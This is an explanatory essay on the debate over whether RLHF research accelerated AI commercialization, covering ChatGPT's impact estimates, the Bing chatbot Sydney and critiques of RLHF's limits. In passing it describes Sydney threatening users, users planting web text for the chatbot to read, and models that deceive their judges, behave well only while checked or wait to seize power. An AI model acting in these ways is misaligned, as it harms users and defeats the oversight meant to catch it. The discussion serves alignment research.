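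Dung and Mai wrote in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that they knew of no leading system trained by iterated amplification and no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general model. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers, and a model then learns from the combined result. So eight years after Christiano's first RLHF project at OpenAI, two of the methods that were supposed to justify it had apparently not reached the leading models. Training on AI feedback did reach them, and it reuses most of RLHF's machinery, which gives some support to the argument about shared parts.

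### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. In his view, RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3, which had a modest market, and ChatGPT, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft. GPT-3 had been available for about two and a half years (Habryka said a year and a half) without anyone turning it into such a product. He said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of the same people worked there.

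Nobody disputed ChatGPT's success. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, and Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw the figure. But the number of users doesn't show what attracted them.

Christiano thought that other factors mattered more. The underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public, whereas its earlier models were mainly for developers, and had made it very easy to try. People also hadn't realised how good language models had become. They learned this from ChatGPT, but he thought they would probably have learned it anyway from GPT-4, which came out less than four months later.

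They also disagreed about who would have developed RLHF if Christiano's group hadn't. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have done the same thing or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had argued forcefully against the work. He wanted an example from a laboratory without such ties. An example from after 2017 could hardly settle the matter, though, because by then every laboratory could read the published research.

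Habryka saw a tension in what defenders of RLHF had told him over the previous two years. They said that others would do the work anyway, but also that their own work made a difference. Christiano answered that somebody would certainly have developed RLHF, and that developing it before it mattered commercially let the next stage of safety research start sooner. His answer is consistent, but it means that the benefit and the harm come from the same head start. Defenders therefore have to show that the head start helped safety research more than it helped sales, which is harder because the follow-up methods have progressed slowly.

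### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka explained how he had checked the figure. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He thought about half of this could vary from year to year, and half of that variation depended on how well products did, which comes to $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which he thought was plausible because ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product.

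Christiano had objected that anyone who credits ChatGPT with so much must also credit the invention of transformers, the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and so on, until the effects add up to far more than there is to explain. He later corrected this himself. When influences are independent, their variances add up, and their sizes don't:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2}$$

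A hundred independent influences of $10 billion each therefore produce a typical variation of √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than $1,000 billion. So there could be many effects as large as the one Habryka proposed.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he was happy to accept the $10 billion figure, which was 2% to 5% of the total. Another participant thought the total was much too high, since big technology companies couldn't hire people fast enough to spend that much. A lower total would make the $10 billion figure harder to believe, because ChatGPT would then have to account for a larger share of AI investment.

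Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, he guessed less than a week. He guessed one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. Habryka thought this money was three to five times as effective at speeding up AGI, because more of it went directly towards AGI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and arrived at 8 to 16 weeks. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives only 3 to 10 weeks, so much of Habryka's estimate probably comes from that small chance.

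| Estimate | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much earlier AGI arrives because of ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | Small, since training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect | At least half |
| How much earlier AGI arrives because of Christiano's own work in 2017–2020 | A few days | No figure |

Christiano's estimate that he sped up AI progress by a few days covers all of his involvement in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI. He also estimated the speedup as a few tenths of a percent over the period, and called both figures wild guesses. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

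Habryka's figures imply that RLHF sped up AI development by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Safety researchers account for all of that speedup only if nobody else would have introduced RLHF around the same time. The more one accepts Christiano's view of Schulman's team, the smaller the safety researchers' share becomes.

None of these numbers comes from data on how investment affects the arrival of AGI, and both men acknowledged that they were guessing. Still, their estimates of ChatGPT's effect are fairly close. Christiano's highest figure is half of Habryka's lowest, but even Habryka's highest is under four months. They disagree more about RLHF's share, and that disagreement matters more for judging the researchers.

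The number of companies in the race may also matter more than a speedup of a few weeks. This was Habryka's main worry. He expected Microsoft and Google to be less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and thought regulation would be much harder with both committed to AI. Another participant replied that dominant companies often welcome regulation because they can afford costs that smaller rivals can't.

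### Two versions of text-davinci

Christiano based his view of how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success partly on two models that OpenAI offered to developers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on good examples and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Head-to-head comparisons he had seen suggested that RLHF had "real but modest effects". He therefore reasoned that a ChatGPT trained only on good dialogues would have been nearly as successful.

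The comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI may have made other changes between the two versions. Neither model was a public chatbot, so the result may not carry over to long conversations. One participant had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small informal Turing tests, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. But ChatGPT seemed able to use more of the earlier conversation, which may have nothing to do with RLHF. Raters in the InstructGPT study had also seen a larger benefit from RLHF, which raised the ratings they gave by more than the supervised tuning before it.

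The most serious gap is that ordinary tasks don't test how a model responds to people trying to make it misbehave. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of users cares a great deal about its worst replies. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but is considerably better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on how well it avoids bad answers. If so, two models could score almost the same on a benchmark and still have very different commercial value.

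Habryka similarly argued that writing enough good dialogues to control a chatbot in fine detail, including keeping it away from controversial statements, would have been much more painful than using RLHF. Christiano agreed that supervised training gives worse results, but thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users soon found that the chatbot, internally named Sydney, could become hostile and threaten them. Habryka thought Sydney provided the missing comparison, because Microsoft had apparently used the next best technique after RLHF and the result was what he called "economically unviable".

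He was relying on a comment that the pseudonymous writer Gwern had posted on *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*. Gwern hypothesized that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF, and later edited the comment to say that this had been confirmed.

There is good evidence that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without training it further. But the Journal didn't say what kind of training was missing.

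The other evidence about RLHF is mixed. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, gave a fairly detailed account of how her team had made the chatbot safer. She described fine-tuning, simulated conversations with hostile users and automatic classification of the results, but didn't mention RLHF. The omission suggests that the team may not have used it, although "fine-tuning" can include RLHF. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, a senior member of the Bing team, wrote that a new choice of chat modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Microsoft was therefore using RLHF by then, but he didn't say when it had started.

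A New Yorker article from late 2023 contradicts the claim that Sydney's lack of RLHF had been confirmed. According to the article, Microsoft used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers. Gwern suspected that Microsoft's sources had blurred the order of events and that this training came after Sydney's release. Gwern also allowed that Microsoft might have used RLHF from the start, but so badly that nobody could tell. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that Sydney had no RLHF at launch. If Gwern's second explanation is right, Habryka was comparing good RLHF with bad RLHF.

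Even if Microsoft skipped RLHF, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It had a newer, more capable base model and could read search results. Jordi Ribas of Microsoft explained that a system called Prometheus combined the language model with Bing's index and rankings. Users tried to plant text on the web for Sydney to find, which wasn't possible with ChatGPT at the time. Parakhin blamed some of the strange behaviour on very long conversations, in which the model lost track of who had said what and continued the argument by predicting the user's next line.

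Another participant thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002, which also had no RLHF, did not, so the lack of RLHF can't be the whole explanation. Habryka conceded that bad training data was a plausible cause, but offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone.

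He had also predicted that Microsoft would have to repair Sydney with RLHF. Parakhin's message in March fits that prediction. But Microsoft changed the prompts in the same update and had already limited the length of conversations, so the later improvement can't be credited to RLHF alone.

A fair test would train two copies of one base model using the same amount of human labour, one on written dialogues and the other with RLHF. Both copies would need the same interface and access to search, and both would have to be tested with hostile users as well as ordinary ones.

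### What "is RLHF good?" can mean

Christiano's and Habryka's positions are easier to compare if we separate several questions that people tend to conflate. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research listed these questions in 2022 and gave his own answers, some of which the table summarises.

| Question | Shlegeris's answer |
|---|---|
| Would RLHF with unaided human judges be enough to align a very powerful AI? | Probably not |
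| Will good alignment plans include training on an overseer's judgements? | Very likely |
| Did the first RLHF papers have any value? | Some |
| Did RLHF work speed up AGI by making AI easier to sell? | Quite plausibly, and this was probably bad |
| Should researchers work on making RLHF itself more efficient? | He wouldn't normally recommend it |
| Should they use RLHF as a part of better oversight methods? | Yes |

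Shlegeris was pessimistic about unaided judges because they sometimes don't know whether an action is good, and sometimes mistake a bad action for a good one. In the second case, training rewards the model for deceiving them. Even perfect feedback wouldn't expose a model that behaves well while it waits for a chance to seize power. He still expected RLHF to be part of a good plan, in the way that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters, will probably be part of one without being an alignment plan itself.

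These answers show that Habryka could be right about sales while Christiano is right that better methods need RLHF. One commenter complained that Shlegeris argued in detail mostly for the less controversial answers and hardly at all for the last one, which matters most for deciding what to research. Christiano's argument about shared parts supplies some of the missing reasoning.

Shlegeris also compared RLHF with other ways of making a model useful, such as writing careful prompts or generating 100 answers and picking the best. He thought RLHF was reasonably likely to be safer than prompting because it brings out more of a model's ability. Suppose a company needs an assistant that can resolve 70% of customer complaints. If this takes a very powerful model with prompting but a much weaker one with RLHF, the company can use the weaker model, which is less able to do something dangerous that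 nobody asked for.

This works if the company stops at 70%. A company that already has the more powerful model may well apply RLHF to that one instead, sell it for harder jobs and use the revenue to train a bigger model. That is the commercial effect Habryka described. Whether RLHF leads companies to deploy weaker or stronger models therefore depends on whether demand for usefulness is limited, and neither man gives a reason to think it is.

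Some commenters thought RLHF was more dangerous than filtering because it pushes a model harder towards whatever its judges mistakenly reward. In one example, a million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a faulty reward model gives one freak sentence a score of 100,000. A filter that accepts any sentence above 99 would pick the freak sentence about once in 10,000 times. In the exact solution of RLHF's third step, a sentence's probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). If all the sentences start out equally likely, the freak one gets more than half of the total probability for any β below about 7,000. At that value, the best ordinary sentence is only about 1.4% more likely than the worst, so no value of β favours good sentences without favouring the freak one much more.

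Capping the scores at 100 would fix this particular example. The difference may also be small in practice. Commenters cited an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained against an imperfect reward model and measured the results with a better one. At the same score from the imperfect reward model, RLHF and picking the best of several answers did about equally well on the better reward model, although RLHF moved the language model further from its starting point.

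### Whether RLHF hides problems

Another objection is that RLHF removes the visible signs of misalignment but leaves the causes in place. Researchers would then have fewer failures to study, and the public would see less reason to worry. The misaligned model that RLHF fixed in chat but not in other settings shows that RLHF can hide misalignment without removing it.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the raw behaviour. They can also train a model with a weak judge and check its answers with a stronger one. He thought RLHF made the most important problems easier to study, because a model has to be trained to please its judges before anyone can watch it learn to mislead them. This is a good answer for researchers inside AI companies, but it helps outsiders less because they often have access only to the finished product.

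He also doubted that visible problems would push companies to find deeper solutions. Without RLHF, he expected them to try "a thousand other hacks" first. Shlegeris agreed that superficially aligned models would fool some researchers and policymakers. But he thought a little RLHF was enough to produce such models, so a boycott by safety researchers wouldn't have made much difference.

Sydney gives some support to Christiano's pessimism. Its problems were embarrassing and widely reported, and Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations. Parakhin complained about his team being distracted by "closing loopholes". In the discussion of *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Gwern argued that events like this rarely work as warnings, because anyone who isn't already worried can dismiss them as minor bugs that are easy to patch. This is only one case, and Microsoft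 did later use RLHF, but Christiano also predicted that companies would use RLHF when they found a problem it could fix.

### Why companies use it without persuasion

Safety methods often fail because they cost too much and companies decide not to use them. Dung and Mai do not list this as a weakness of RLHF. RLHF makes models more helpful and reduces behaviour such as insulting users, which companies want to avoid whether or not they care about catastrophic risk.

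If Habryka is right that earlier chatbots failed commercially because companies couldn't stop them from saying unacceptable things, then RLHF attracted investment partly by restraining models. The same training could have made a chatbot harder to misuse and brought in more money to build the next one. That would make it harder to separate RLHF's historical effect on safety from its effect on capability.

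Companies have a reliable commercial incentive to restrain their models only where customers, journalists or regulators would notice. A company loses sales if its chatbot insults people, but not if the model has learned to behave well only while someone is checking. Dung and Mai list this kind of deception among the conditions in which RLHF can fail, along with abilities too advanced for people to judge and good behaviour that doesn't extend beyond the situations covered in training.

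Their analysis is theoretical and, as they say, exploratory. It suggests that the other methods companies can adopt cheaply, such as training on AI feedback, have almost all the same weaknesses as RLHF because they fit into the same training process. If so, adding them would protect much less than the number of methods suggests. Ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times, but if they all fail under the same conditions, they would fail together one time in ten.
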